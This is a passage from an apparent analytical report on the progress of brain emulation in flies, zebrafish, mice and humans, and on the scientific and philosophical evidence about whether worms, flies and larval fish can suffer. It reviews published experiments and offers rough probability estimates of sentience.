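The model behind Eon's fly covers only the brain. Two maps published in 2026 also include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. The first, of a female, appeared in *Nature* in June. The neurobiologist Rachel Wilson, who worked on it, describes the earlier maps as "kind of a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. Wilson and colleagues found that most neurons controlling a body part get their strongest input from sensory neurons in that part. The central regions of the brain seem to influence these local loops only weakly. If that is right, a brain-only model is missing much of what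 produces a fly's behaviour.

The second map, of a male, came out on 3 September. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. Google, the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and their collaborators spent about ten years on it. They valued the fly because it has a short life, stereotyped behaviour and a long history in genetics, and because no one can yet map a human brain. With maps of both sexes, they can look for the wiring behind courtship and aggression.

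A brain map still has to be turned into a model, but that can happen quickly once the data are public. Six days later, BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project* reported that people online were using the map to train simulated fly brains to play *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*.

### The larval zebrafish

Researchers recorded activity across the zebrafish brain before they mapped its wiring. In 2013 they filmed about 80,000 neurons in a larva's brain at once, more than in any whole-brain recording of a fly. Larvae are transparent, so a microscope can see most of the brain without surgery. They also breathe through their skin for about two weeks, so researchers can hold them still in gel for long periods without anaesthetic. Zanichelli and colleagues count this among the advantages of the species, though it would not be an advantage to someone choosing an animal mainly to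 avoid suffering.

The main current project records a larva's activity and then maps the same animal's wiring. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google showed a larva moving patterns, flashes of light and other scenes for about two hours while recording more than 70,000 of its neurons roughly once a second. They then sliced and imaged its brain. Schons says this took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019. The team published the activity data in March 2025 and had released a preliminary version of the combined activity and wiring data by September 2026. According to Januszewski and Jain, a fully proofread map of the brain was still to come.

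The models are correspondingly modest. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) used the real wiring of about 3,000 brainstem neurons and simple linear equations to reproduce how a fish holds its gaze steady, leaving out the rest of the brain. Liu and colleagues (2024) modelled how larvae keep their place in a current by watching the scene drift past. They represented whole groups of neurons by their average firing rates and gave the model a realistic swimming body, then a robotic one, which held its position in moving water. Google's researchers trained a neural network to predict the next frames of brain activity from the previous ones. It includes none of the fish's wiring, so by this report's definitions it is a simulation at most.

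### Mouse cortex, mapped and simulated

Light cannot reach most of a mouse's brain, unlike a larval fish's. The MICrONS consortium, which began work in 2016, therefore concentrated on one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a single mouse over 14 sessions while it watched films, then sliced the tissue and traced its wiring. The results, published in 2025, cover some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The mapped volume is about 0.2 percent of the brain, and by January 2025 people had fully proofread only around 1,700 of its long output fibres.

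Researchers have simulated much more brain tissue than they have fully mapped. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications announced a model of the entire mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, running on the Fugaku supercomputer. Each neuron has several compartments, which makes it far more detailed than a neuron in Shiu's fly model. But no complete map of the mouse cortex exists, so the model's connections could not come from one. The model also leaves out most of a mouse's neurons, which lie outside the cortex, including about 52 million in the cerebellum. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the simulation, also co-wrote the 2025 report that recommends detailed work on small animals.

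Some researchers have gone straight to the human brain. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed, for about five minutes of biological time. Schons explains that the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. The simulation shows that a shortage of computing power will not force researchers to start with simpler animals, though it did not emulate a person.

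### What a whole mouse would cost

A lack of data does hold them back. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, that proofreading the result would cost another $7–21 billion, and that the job would take up to 17 years. Schons now estimates about five years and $100 million, but elsewhere in the same essay gives a figure in the low hundreds of millions for the first mouse. The Wellcome estimate works out to $100–300 per neuron, and the lowest newer estimate to about $1.40.

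Three inventions account for the difference. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own combination of colours, so software is less likely to confuse it with its neighbours. Google's PATHFINDER program cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a team that has imaged whole mouse brains with expansion microscopy, but at a resolution far too low to trace all the wiring. Nobody has yet produced a full wiring map of a mouse brain with these methods. Proofreading a rodent neuron still costs about $1,000, or $70 billion for a whole mouse brain, so the new estimate depends almost entirely on automation.

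The official plans are slower. A $150 million programme of the US National Institutes of Health, begun in 2023, aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. One of its largest projects, a $33 million effort led by Harvard, faced changes in federal funding in early 2025, although the technical work seems to have continued. To keep to its schedule, Eon will probably need either a much faster mapping project or to infer the wiring, as Blue Brain did.

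A map would be only part of an emulation. Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, but admits that it could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer. The estimate assumes that researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, probably a zebrafish, which might cost $100 million and take three to eight years. In May 2026 the Allen Institute gave the same time range for both the fish and the fly. In December 2025, *Carboncopies Connect*, the newsletter of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, stated that there was no validated working model of any brain, including those with only a few hundred neurons.

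### How closely practice has followed the order

Listing the main models by date makes the departures from the ascending order easy to see.

| Year | What the model covers | Neurons | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2011 | Worm, whole nervous system (OpenWorm) | 302 | measured |
| 2015 | Rat, block of cortex (Blue Brain) | about 31,000 | inferred |
| 2020 | Mouse, column of visual cortex | about 231,000 | inferred |
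| 2024 | Fly, whole brain (Shiu) | about 127,400 | measured |
| 2024 | Worm, part of nervous system (BAAIWorm) | 136 | measured, with fitted strengths |
| 2024 | Zebrafish larva, part of brainstem | about 3,000 | measured |
| 2024 | Human, whole brain (Fudan) | 86 billion | inferred |
| 2025 | Mouse, whole cortex (Fugaku) | about 9 million | inferred |

The models with measured wiring roughly follow the proposed order, starting with the worm and reaching the fly and the fish more than a decade later. The models with inferred wiring start with the rat. The ascending order therefore describes fairly well which nervous systems researchers can measure, but not which ones they are willing to simulate.

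How much this matters for suffering depends partly on whether a block of cortex without a body could feel anything. If it could, some of the harm that the ascending order is meant to prevent has already happened, and lessons from the fly can only reduce suffering in future mammalian runs. Someone proposing the order now would also have to persuade several well-funded groups to slow down or stop. If only a whole emulated brain could suffer, there is still time to prevent the harm, because none of the rodent models is close to emulating a whole brain.

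Researchers choose their animals for practical reasons. The best technical case for starting small, made in Asterisk, is that microscopes can see only about 750 micrometres into living tissue, so the worm, the fly and the larval zebrafish are the only standard laboratory animals whose whole brains researchers can hope to film. Fly researchers also cite the low cost of keeping flies and the excellent genetic tools. Mouse researchers point to the mouse brain's similarity to the human brain and its usefulness for medicine. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a successful mouse emulation to trigger massive investment in a human one, and count this in the mouse's favour.

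None of these accounts gives the welfare of the animals or the emulations as a reason for the order. Schons leaves ethics outside the scope of the essay. The Carboncopies Foundation is writing an ethical framework for brain emulation, but describes it in terms of researchers' responsibilities, patients' access and consent, and the effects on society. Zanichelli and colleagues come closest to a welfare argument when they suggest that emulated mice might replace some experiments on living ones, which is a reason to emulate mice sooner.

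## Whether worms and flies can suffer

Starting with worms and flies looks most attractive if those animals probably feel nothing. In the formula for expected suffering, this means that p, the probability that the living animal is sentient, is low. Nobody can measure p directly, so researchers look for markers of sentience. According to York University's summary of the method, they identify behaviour and anatomy associated with conscious processing in humans and search for similar features in other animals.

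The best-known list has eight markers and was drawn up by a team led by Birch after a request from the British government. The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* credits the team's work with leading the UK to recognise octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient in a 2022 law. Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023) find in *What if worms were sentient?* that *C. elegans* satisfies five of the eight markers.

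| Criterion | Does *C. elegans* satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Receptors for harmful stimuli (nociceptors) | yes |
| 2. Brain regions that combine information from different senses | yes, but disputed |
| 3. Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | not counted |
| 4. Responses to harm that change with drugs or the body's own chemicals | yes |
| 5. Trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining a reward | yes, through a very simple circuit |
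| 6. Flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound | not counted |
| 7. Associative learning | yes |
| 8. Seeking pain relief when injured | not counted |

Zalucki and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts this framework should consider worms highly likely to be sentient. They do not accept that conclusion themselves, and in their study they try to find out how a worm can do so much with so few neurons.

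### What the worm can do

Worms back away from harmful heat, acids and heavy metals. Morphine makes them less likely to avoid heat, and their own opiate-like chemicals weaken their response to harm when food is nearby. They also learn. In one experiment, worms repeatedly exposed to a smell together with an unpleasant acid then avoided the smell for up to 24 hours, a long time for an animal that lives two or three weeks.

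Some worm behaviour suggests lasting internal states. After an electric shock, a worm speeds up and ignores food for a while, which the experimenters compared to fear. Hunger also changes worms' choices. Researchers put a strip of copper ions or concentrated fructose, both harmful to worms, between worms and a smell that usually means food. The worms were more likely to cross if the smell was stronger, the barrier was weaker or they hadn't eaten for several hours. In a person, this would look like weighing discomfort against a reward.

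The wiring map lets researchers look for the neurons responsible. Zalucki and colleagues examined a similar case, in which hunger changes how a worm responds to octanol, a chemical it dislikes. From earlier experiments that destroyed, silenced or activated individual neurons, they pieced together a circuit of only five cells. Two sensory neurons detect food and octanol. Two interneurons, which lie between the senses and the muscles, adjust the response, and a third passes on the command to move. Similar circuits in the human spinal cord, retina and primary visual cortex are neither necessary nor sufficient for experience, so Zalucki and colleagues conclude that the worm's trade-off is not evidence of experience.

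This is good evidence that the trade-off can happen without any feeling, but weaker evidence that the worm has no feelings, since the five neurons belong to a larger system. About 180 of the worm's neurons form a ring and several clusters in the head, where interneurons combine signals from different senses. Whether this amounts to a brain that integrates information is disputed. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argued in a 2022 commentary that the worm has little centralised processing and fails the criterion on integrative brain regions. Weir, in *What It's Like To Be A Worm*, says the small number of neurons may be misleading if a lot happens inside each one, and takes OpenWorm's slow progress as a sign of how little anyone understands these neurons.

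Zalucki and colleagues also question whether experience helps explain behaviour once we know which neurons produce it. But the same argument would cast doubt on human pain. A complete wiring diagram of a person in pain would presumably explain their behaviour too, and we would not conclude that the pain was unreal.

### Irvine's case against the tests

The worm's results could be evidence about whether worms feel pain or about whether the tests can detect it. Irvine (2020), in *Developing valid behavioural indicators of animal pain*, uses them to judge the tests. She assumes that worms feel no pain and reasons that no behaviour found in worms can by itself show that another animal feels pain.

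She argues that tracking an animal's pain is different from establishing that it can feel pain. Veterinary researchers score rats' pain from changes in their eyes, ears, cheeks and whiskers. This works because rats can feel pain and these reflexes usually accompany it. If we did not already know that rats were sentient, the same reflexes would be poor evidence that they were, because nociception alone could cause them.

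Irvine reviews 14 criteria that the biologist Lynne Sneddon and colleagues proposed in 2014, and accepts only one as stated, learning to avoid a place associated with harm. She rejects nociceptors with central processing, physiological stress and sensitivity to the body's own painkillers, since worms have all of these. Sensitivity to painkilling drugs adds nothing, because animals with nociceptors always seem to have some built-in way of damping them. Long-term avoidance and trade-offs count only if they involve complex learning or decisions. Goldfish, for example, remember where in a tank they were shocked, while a worm avoiding a smell may just be moving down a chemical gradient.

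The effect on our estimates can be large. Suppose we think an animal has a 20 percent chance of being sentient, and it passes a test that 90 percent of sentient animals pass (these numbers are invented). The probability that it is sentient rises to 69 percent if only 10 percent of insentient animals pass the test, but to only 31 percent if half of them do. Anyone who agrees with Irvine about worms should therefore give less weight to a fly's success on the same tests.

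Irvine admits that her assumption about worms may beg the question. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, think it would be wrong to abandon a test just because worms pass it, since nobody can rule out that worms are sentient. They propose looking at how an animal makes the trade-off. In the worm, a single neuron may receive signals to go forward and signals to reverse, and in effect add them up. Hunger changes the result by weakening one of the signals. Brown and Birch find no sign that the worm represents the food itself, its surroundings or its own condition. They conclude that the worm's trade-offs have none of the features that would make them good evidence of sentience, while those of rats, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some.

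### Andrews's case for assuming that all animals are conscious

In *What is it like to be a crab?*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews says she thinks worms would be good subjects for research on consciousness because they have senses, memory and a mapped nervous system. Most researchers leave them out because they assume worms aren't conscious. But biologists normally study a simple system before a complicated one, and Andrews compares starting with mammals to learning how machines add by taking apart an electric calculator instead of an abacus.

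In a later paper, which she summarises on her website, Andrews says that we can accept that the worm is conscious, reject the particular markers it satisfies, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She chooses the third option because she thinks that deciding which animals are conscious requires a secure theory of consciousness, and that we do not have one. She argues that researchers would make more progress towards a theory if they assumed that all animals were conscious and asked how their experiences differed.

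Tim Bayne and colleagues (2024) reply that few people would want to make this assumption, which would have to cover placozoans, tiny flat animals with no neurons. Others, such as the philosopher Mike Dacey, object to having a default at all. Dacey thinks researchers should not accept any hypothesis just because no one has disproved it.

Sebo's *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026) offers a way to accept part of Andrews's proposal. It separates the hypothesis that best fits the evidence from the one that is most useful for research, and argues that the second can reasonably include more animals. This seems right. Assuming that worms are conscious may lead to good experiments, but gives us no reason to set p to 1. The assumption does answer the complaint that markers can only confirm what researchers already suspected, because researchers have to study animals that seem unlikely to be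 conscious before they can conclude that those animals aren't.

### How flies score

For a long time, most entomologists thought insects could not feel pain. An influential 1984 review gave insects' supposed lack of nociceptors as one reason. Researchers have since found several kinds in insects, as Faunalytics' *It's Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don't Feel Pain* explains, but they have also found that insects lack the opioid receptors the review attributed to them.

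Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, applied the eight criteria to six orders of insects, drawing on more than 350 studies. Adult flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites satisfied six criteria, which is strong evidence for pain under the framework. Adults of most other orders and some juveniles satisfied three or four. Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but there was little research either way for many combinations of insect and criterion.

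The fly meets six criteria and the worm five, so by this count the fly does not look much more likely to be sentient. But the evidence for the fly is better. Researchers are very confident that adult insects have brain regions that integrate the senses, and have found pathways that carry signals of harm to those regions. People still argue about whether the worm has such regions.

In one experiment, hungry flies were less likely than well-fed ones to jump away from extreme heat. Decapitated flies could still jump, but hunger no longer made a difference, so the adjustment must happen in the brain. A sceptic can accept this and point out that hunger also changes a worm's response to harm.

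### Lasting sensitivity after an injury

Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran the fly experiment that has attracted the most attention, reported in *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*. They amputated one leg from some of the flies, which damaged the nerve, and later put the flies on a heated surface. Uninjured flies escaped when the surface reached 42°C. The injured ones left at 38°C, according to Life Lines' *Chronic pain after an injury*.

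Khuong and colleagues report that the injury also affected the central nervous system, where it killed neurons that release GABA, a chemical that inhibits other neurons. With less inhibition, the escape circuit responded to stimuli that would not normally trigger it. Similar changes probably contribute to chronic pain in people.

The University of Sydney, whose researchers ran the study, said in its press release *First genetic evidence that insects experience chronic pain* (2019) that the study "proves" insects experience chronic pain. But the flies' behaviour can be explained without pain, because losing inhibition makes a circuit easier to trigger whether or not the animal feels anything when it fires. Irvine makes the same point about nociceptors, which become more sensitive around an injury and so protect it automatically. The experiment shows that flies share part of the mechanism behind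 human chronic pain. How much this raises the probability that they feel it depends on how important that part is.

### Bees, heat and sugar

Some of the best behavioural evidence comes from bumblebees, and it applies to flies only if the two are alike in this respect. Brown and Birch describe an experiment in which bees chose between feeders marked with different colours. Some feeders offered concentrated sugar water, but the bees had to stand on a surface heated to 55°C to drink it. The others were at room temperature. When both kinds offered equally concentrated sugar water, the bees overwhelmingly chose the cool feeders. When the cool feeders offered much weaker sugar water, most bees chose the heated ones. At concentrations in between, the bees were more evenly divided.

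The bees chose before landing, so they must have relied on what they had learned about the colours or locations rather than on the heat and sugar themselves. When the experimenters later repeated the test with empty feeders, the bees showed the same pattern of choices, though this test included only ten bees.

This is better evidence than the worm's behaviour at a copper barrier, where two chemicals act on the animal directly. But Brown and Birch describe three ways an animal might make trade-offs without feeling anything. Evolution may have given it a fixed rule, one unconscious drive may suppress another, or an unconscious reward signal may have taught it a habit. The results with empty feeders count against a fixed rule but fit a learned habit very well. The bees could have learned a single value for each colour, already lowered to account for the heat.

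We can't easily choose between these explanations, because nobody seems to have established whether people can make this kind of trade-off unconsciously, and nobody knows whether the species that make trade-offs are also the ones that show other markers. The theory behind the test is uncertain too. The physiologist Michel Cabanac argued that pleasure and pain evolved as a common currency for comparing very different goods and harms. But people in severe pain often find it harder to compare their options, so an animal that is suffering badly may not make careful trade-offs either.

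Bees also tend their injuries. In 2024, researchers from Lars Chittka's laboratory in London touched bumblebees on one antenna with a probe heated to 65°C. For the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other, and more than bees did after being touched with an unheated probe. This contradicts an old claim that insects ignore their wounds, but the grooming could still be a reflex directed at an irritated spot. Irvine thinks wound-tending is hard to interpret for this reason, and would be more impressed by an animal that learned which activities would aggravate an injury and avoided them.

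### The comparison with the midbrain

The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued from the structure of the insect brain rather than from a count of behaviours. Their 2016 paper starts with the claim that, in vertebrates, the midbrain and other regions below the cortex are enough for basic experience. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker had defended this view by pointing to children born with little or no cortex, and to cats and rodents whose cortex had been removed in experiments. Some of these children and animals could still orient themselves by sight, play or defend themselves.

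Barron and Klein then explain that those regions would be enough because they combine information about the animal's body, needs and surroundings into one model, centred on the animal, that it uses to decide what to do. Insects seem to have something similar. In a 2015 experiment that Weir describes, a tethered fly walked on a floating ball that moved a virtual scene around it, while a microscope recorded its brain activity. A region called the central complex tracked which way the fly was facing, like a compass. In the analogy between insect and vertebrate brains, the central complex corresponds to a midbrain region that processes space, and the mushroom bodies, which store memories, correspond to regions that help vertebrates choose actions.

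If the claim about vertebrates is right, this makes a fairly strong case that flies have experiences. Brian Key, one of Zalucki's co-authors, rejects that claim and thinks that experience requires a cortex and that even fish are unconscious. One can also accept Merker's evidence but doubt the explanation. A robot vacuum cleaner keeps track of its position and battery level, but few people think it has experiences. So something more than a model of this kind must matter, and nobody knows whether flies have it.

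The analogy also separates flies from worms less cleanly than Barron and Klein intended. They argued that worms were not conscious because worms could only search for food at random and could not return to where it had been. Zalucki and colleagues cite a later experiment in which worms learned which way to turn in a T-shaped maze and still turned that way after the experimenters removed the food cues. They argue that if navigation is enough for consciousness, worms should qualify too. However, a worm could learn to turn in one direction without a map of the maze, so the result is better evidence against Barron and Klein's description of worms than for worm experience.

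### Expert opinion and published probabilities

In April 2024, Andrews, Birch and Sebo launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which Andrews says they worked out with 39 other scholars. According to the declaration, there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. The declaration does not mention nematodes. It closely matches Birch's classification of adult insects as sentience candidates and nematodes as investigation priorities, which is unsurprising because he helped write both.

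Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, treats the declaration as a sign that scientific opinion is moving. The declaration is less useful for estimating p, because people who disagreed did not have to sign and a "realistic possibility" could mean 5 percent or 50 percent. *Scientists call for reexamination of animal consciousness* (Why Evolution Is True, 2024) repeats the standard objection that natural selection can produce useful reflexes that look conscious but are not.

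A 2020 survey of philosophers, which Andrews cites, gives a better idea of how opinions are spread. About 35 percent accepted or leaned towards accepting that flies are conscious, 24 percent that worms are, and 65 percent that fish are. These percentages are shares of philosophers and do not measure how likely any of them thought it was that these animals are conscious. In a 2017 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser gave two probabilities that fruit flies are conscious, 10 and 25 percent, and thought the higher one was closer to his real view. The lower one matches Clatterbuck's rough figure for small invertebrates.

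Most of these figures concern consciousness in general. The probability of sentience should be somewhat lower, because a conscious animal might have only experiences that feel neither good nor bad, and then it could not suffer. But Birch warns that an animal might be sentient without feeling pain, and most of the experiments on insects test only for pain.

A rough calculation shows how the evidence might combine. Let m be the probability that something like a midbrain is enough for sentience. Suppose flies have a 70 percent chance of being sentient if it is enough and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. Then

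p(fly) = 0.7m + 0.05(1 − m).

Someone who sides mostly with Key might set m at 0.1, which makes p about 12 percent. Setting m at 0.6 makes p 44 percent. For the worm, which shows little sign of modelling its surroundings, 10 percent and 1 percent seem more reasonable than 70 and 5, which puts p between about 2 and 6 percent. The inputs are judgements, and other people could defend different ones, so a range of 10 to 50 percent for the adult fly and 1 to 15 percent for the worm seems defensible. The two estimates should usually rise and fall together, because anyone who thinks a very simple nervous system is enough for sentience has to raise both.

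Mice are almost certainly sentient, so uncertainty about whether flies are sentient makes a fly run only two to ten times less bad in expectation than a mouse run. The example in which a fly run was 1/1000 as bad therefore depends mostly on other factors, especially how intensely a fly can suffer. Uncertainty about sentience alone makes a worm run 7 to 100 times less bad in expectation than a mouse run.

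The disagreement about flies is mainly over theories of consciousness. If experience requires a cortex, as Key believes, no experiment on fly behaviour will show that flies have experiences. People who think experience depends on how an animal processes information could still change their minds. The fly's wiring map may help, because researchers can use it to try to trace how a hungry fly decides to put up with heat. If a handful of neurons are responsible, as in the worm, estimates of the chance that flies can suffer should fall.

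## Fish pain and the larval zebrafish

The next animal after the fly is a vertebrate, the zebrafish. Researchers who hope to emulate one usually mean a larva five to seven days after fertilisation. The larva is transparent at that age, so a microscope can record activity across almost the whole brain. It has only about 100,000 neurons, fewer than an adult fly, while an adult zebrafish has about 10 million. The time for such recordings is short, because pigment obscures the brain of an ordinary zebrafish within a week or two. Zanichelli and colleagues think that a full model of the larval brain could help to validate brain emulation in general.

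Whether such a larva can suffer depends partly on whether any fish can, which biologists have debated for more than twenty years, mostly using evidence from adult trout. It also depends on how much of the adult's brain is working after five days, which far fewer people have studied.

### The experiments on adult fish

In the early 2000s Lynne Sneddon, whose criteria for animal pain Irvine later reviewed, found nociceptors in the heads of rainbow trout. Sneddon and colleagues then injected acetic acid or bee venom into the lips of some of the fish. According to the summary in *Physiological and Behavioural Responses to Noxious Stimuli in the Atlantic Cod* (Eckroth and colleagues, 2014), these trout breathed faster, took longer to start eating again, rocked their bodies, and rubbed their lips against the gravel or the tank wall. They rocked and rubbed less after a painkiller.

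Another of Sneddon's experiments tested whether the acid distracted the fish. Trout normally avoid an unfamiliar object in their tank, but trout injected with acid stayed close to it. When they were also given morphine, they avoided it again. People in pain also have trouble attending to other things. Elwood (2021), in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, concludes that responses like these must involve central processing and go beyond reflexes. Elwood considers pain in fish a distinct possibility, but not proven.

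In Sneddon's best-known later experiment, from 2011, zebrafish could choose between two chambers. One had gravel, plants and a view of other fish, and the other was bare. The fish preferred the furnished chamber, even after an injection of acid. But when Sneddon dissolved lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, in the water of the bare chamber, the fish injected with acid moved there. Fish injected with saline stayed in the furnished chamber.

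This looks like an animal giving up something it likes for relief, which is the last of the eight markers Birch's team used. A simpler explanation is that an irritated fish swims about until the irritation stops. It would then end up in the chamber with the anaesthetic without wanting relief or knowing where to find it. Woodlice gather in damp places in a similar way, because they keep walking when they are dry and slow down when they are not. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would have to show that the fish go back to the bare chamber because they remember it.

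Birch describes a different kind of evidence, an experiment in which goldfish had to risk an electric shock to reach food. Their choices depended on both how strong a shock they expected and how long they had gone without eating.

### The argument from the missing cortex

Brian Key thinks none of this behaviour proves that fish feel pain. He holds that experience requires a cortex, which would also rule out pain in flies. In *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, Key (2015) complains that many biologists treat a fish's reaction to harm as proof of pain. He says others confuse pain with nociception, or give fish the benefit of the doubt without considering what neural machinery the experience would need.

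The neuroscientist James Rose had made the main argument in 2002. People and other mammals with little working cortex can still pull away from something harmful, and even grimace or cry out, so the spinal cord and brainstem must be able to produce such behaviour alone. In people, however, awareness of pain seems to depend on the cortex. Fish have a spinal cord and a brainstem but no cortex, so we can explain their behaviour completely without supposing that they feel anything. Key adds that the cortex works through particular features, including layers of neurons and dense two-way connections between regions, and that the fish forebrain lacks them.

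The argument also depends on the premise that nothing else in a fish does the cortex's job. Birds give us reason to doubt this. They have no layered neocortex either, but Birch cites good evidence that part of their forebrain, the pallium, works in much the same way, and few scientists now doubt that birds are sentient, so sentience doesn't seem to require layers. A defender of Key can accept this and still deny that fish are sentient, because nobody knows how closely the fish pallium resembles a bird's in function.

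A second reply compares pain with sight. Humans need a visual cortex to see consciously, and fish have none, yet we don't call them blind. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they cannot see. A fish could therefore, in principle, find its way around with no visual experience.

The midbrain theory that Barron and Klein applied to insects fits fish much better. Fish have the same structures that Bjorn Merker thinks make mammals sentient, whereas applying the theory to insects depends on an analogy between unrelated structures. Even lampreys, which belong to the oldest surviving branch of vertebrates, have versions of the structures Merker describes. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp also looked for sentience below the cortex, but Birch reports that he stayed agnostic about fish because nobody had shown that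 electrically stimulating the relevant regions in fish produces the coordinated emotional behaviour it produces in mammals.

Rose and Merker both cited humans and animals without a working cortex. Rose interpreted their reactions as behaviour without awareness, while Merker interpreted some of the same kinds of behaviour as signs of awareness. More experiments on trout will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how to interpret mammals.

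Birch thinks both sides have been overconfident, and that a tenable midbrain theory together with the behavioural evidence is enough to make adult fish sentience candidates. *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)* quotes a similarly cautious view from the European Food Safety Authority's animal welfare panel, which found evidence that some fish have "brain structures potentially capable of experiencing pain and fear".

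### Whether the results hold up

Critics have also challenged the experiments themselves. Rose objected that Sneddon's injections were enormous for such small animals and that, given the dose, the trout went back to eating surprisingly soon. In 2008 Newby and Stevens injected trout with acetic acid and saw neither the rocking nor the rubbing that Sneddon had reported. Sneddon attributed this to differences in procedure, which would mean that the two most vivid signs of pain in trout appear only under some laboratory conditions.

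Other effects of the acid have been easier to reproduce. *A Novel Behavioral Fish Model of Nociception for Testing Analgesics*, a 2011 study of adult zebrafish that Stevens also worked on, found that injecting 10 percent acetic acid into the lips made the fish much less active for an hour. Saline had little effect, and 5 percent acid had an intermediate one. Morphine reduced the response, and naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, cancelled the morphine's effect. So fish clearly respond to acid through a system that resembles ours, but researchers disagree about whether they feel pain.

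In 2022, Georgia Mason and Michelle Lavery argued that a response cannot be good evidence of pain if an animal can also produce it without consciousness. This rules out some learned responses as well as simple reflexes. A rat whose spinal cord has been cut can learn to keep a leg raised to avoid a shock, even though no signal from the leg reaches its brain. Birch accepts that their criticisms leave room for doubt about whether fish are sentient, but not enough to make the possibility negligible.

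### What acid does to a five-day-old larva

Experiments on larvae have mostly followed the pattern of those on adults, using an irritant, a measure of movement and a painkiller. In *Reduction in activity by noxious chemical stimulation is ameliorated by immersion* (2017), Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri, Sneddon and colleagues placed five-day-old larvae in individual wells, 25 at a time. They filmed the larvae for ten minutes, added an acid to the water and filmed for another ten. Each treatment used 450 larvae.

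| Added to the water | pH | Time spent active |
|---|---|---|
| Tank water only | 7.2 | no change |
| Acetic acid, 0.01% | 3.6 | rose |
| Acetic acid, 0.1% | 3.3 | fell |
| Acetic acid, 0.25% | 3.1 | fell |
| Citric acid, 0.1% | 3.1 | rose |
| Citric acid, 1% | 2.8 | rose, but not clearly more than in the controls |
| Citric acid, 5% | 2.6 | rose |

The fall in activity at the two higher concentrations of acetic acid resembles the adult response. Lopez-Luna and colleagues suggest that the increases in activity were attempts to escape. Acidity alone cannot explain the pattern, because the strongest acetic acid and the weakest citric acid had the same pH but opposite effects. Water this acidic also kills larvae after two hours or more, so a larva that stops swimming might be in pain or might be starting to die.

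The painkillers help separate these possibilities. The team repeated the test with 0.1 percent acetic acid after keeping larvae for 40 minutes in water containing a drug. Activity did not fall in larvae given aspirin at 2.5 milligrams per litre, lidocaine at 5 or morphine at 48. Aspirin and lidocaine did not work at 1 milligram per litre, and flunixin, another anti-inflammatory drug, did not work at either dose tested. If the larvae had slowed down only because the acid was poisoning them, aspirin should not have helped.

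The larvae were therefore probably responding to signals from their nociceptors, which is not enough to show that they felt pain. Lidocaine stops nerves from carrying signals, so it would prevent the response whether or not the larvae felt anything. Morphine acts on the brain as well, but it also makes worms less likely to avoid heat, so Irvine gives such results no weight.

Researchers also disagree about which change in movement to look for. *Behavioural responses of fish larvae modulated by analgesic drugs* (2017) reports that larvae in carbonated water became less active. *Respiratory depression and analgesia by opioid drugs in freely behaving larval zebrafish* reports that larvae in formalin swam faster for the first three minutes, and that the opioid fentanyl reduced the increase. For *Advancing Zebrafish (Danio rerio) Welfare Using Immersion Analgesics*, Rocha, Félix and colleagues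 (2025) searched for studies that gave zebrafish painkillers dissolved in their water. They found only six that met their criteria, five of them on five-day-old larvae. They are convinced that fish feel pain, but admit that there are no established indicators of it. If researchers can count either faster or slower swimming as a sign of pain, almost any irritant will seem to cause it.

### Fear, stress and the choice of temperature

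Frightened mammals often respond less to injury, which frees them to run or fight. Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of stress, fear and anxiety on the nociceptive responses*, looked for the same effect in five-day-old zebrafish larvae, using ten groups of 25 for each treatment. Acid alone made the larvae swim faster but for less of the time (the abstract says they swam more slowly, which contradicts the results). Larvae that had first spent a minute out of water, or ten minutes with a substance that injured fish release, showed neither change when exposed to acid.

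A minute in the air and acid each reduced the time larvae spent active, but the two together did not. Opposite effects cancelling out can't explain this, though they might explain the results for swimming speed, which air lowered and acid raised. The result suggests that larvae can turn down their response to harm. Stress can have the reverse effect in adults, at least when it is prolonged. *Opioidergic modulation of stress-induced hyperalgesia in adult zebrafish* found that stressed fish reacted more strongly to acid, and that morphine reduced the extra reaction.

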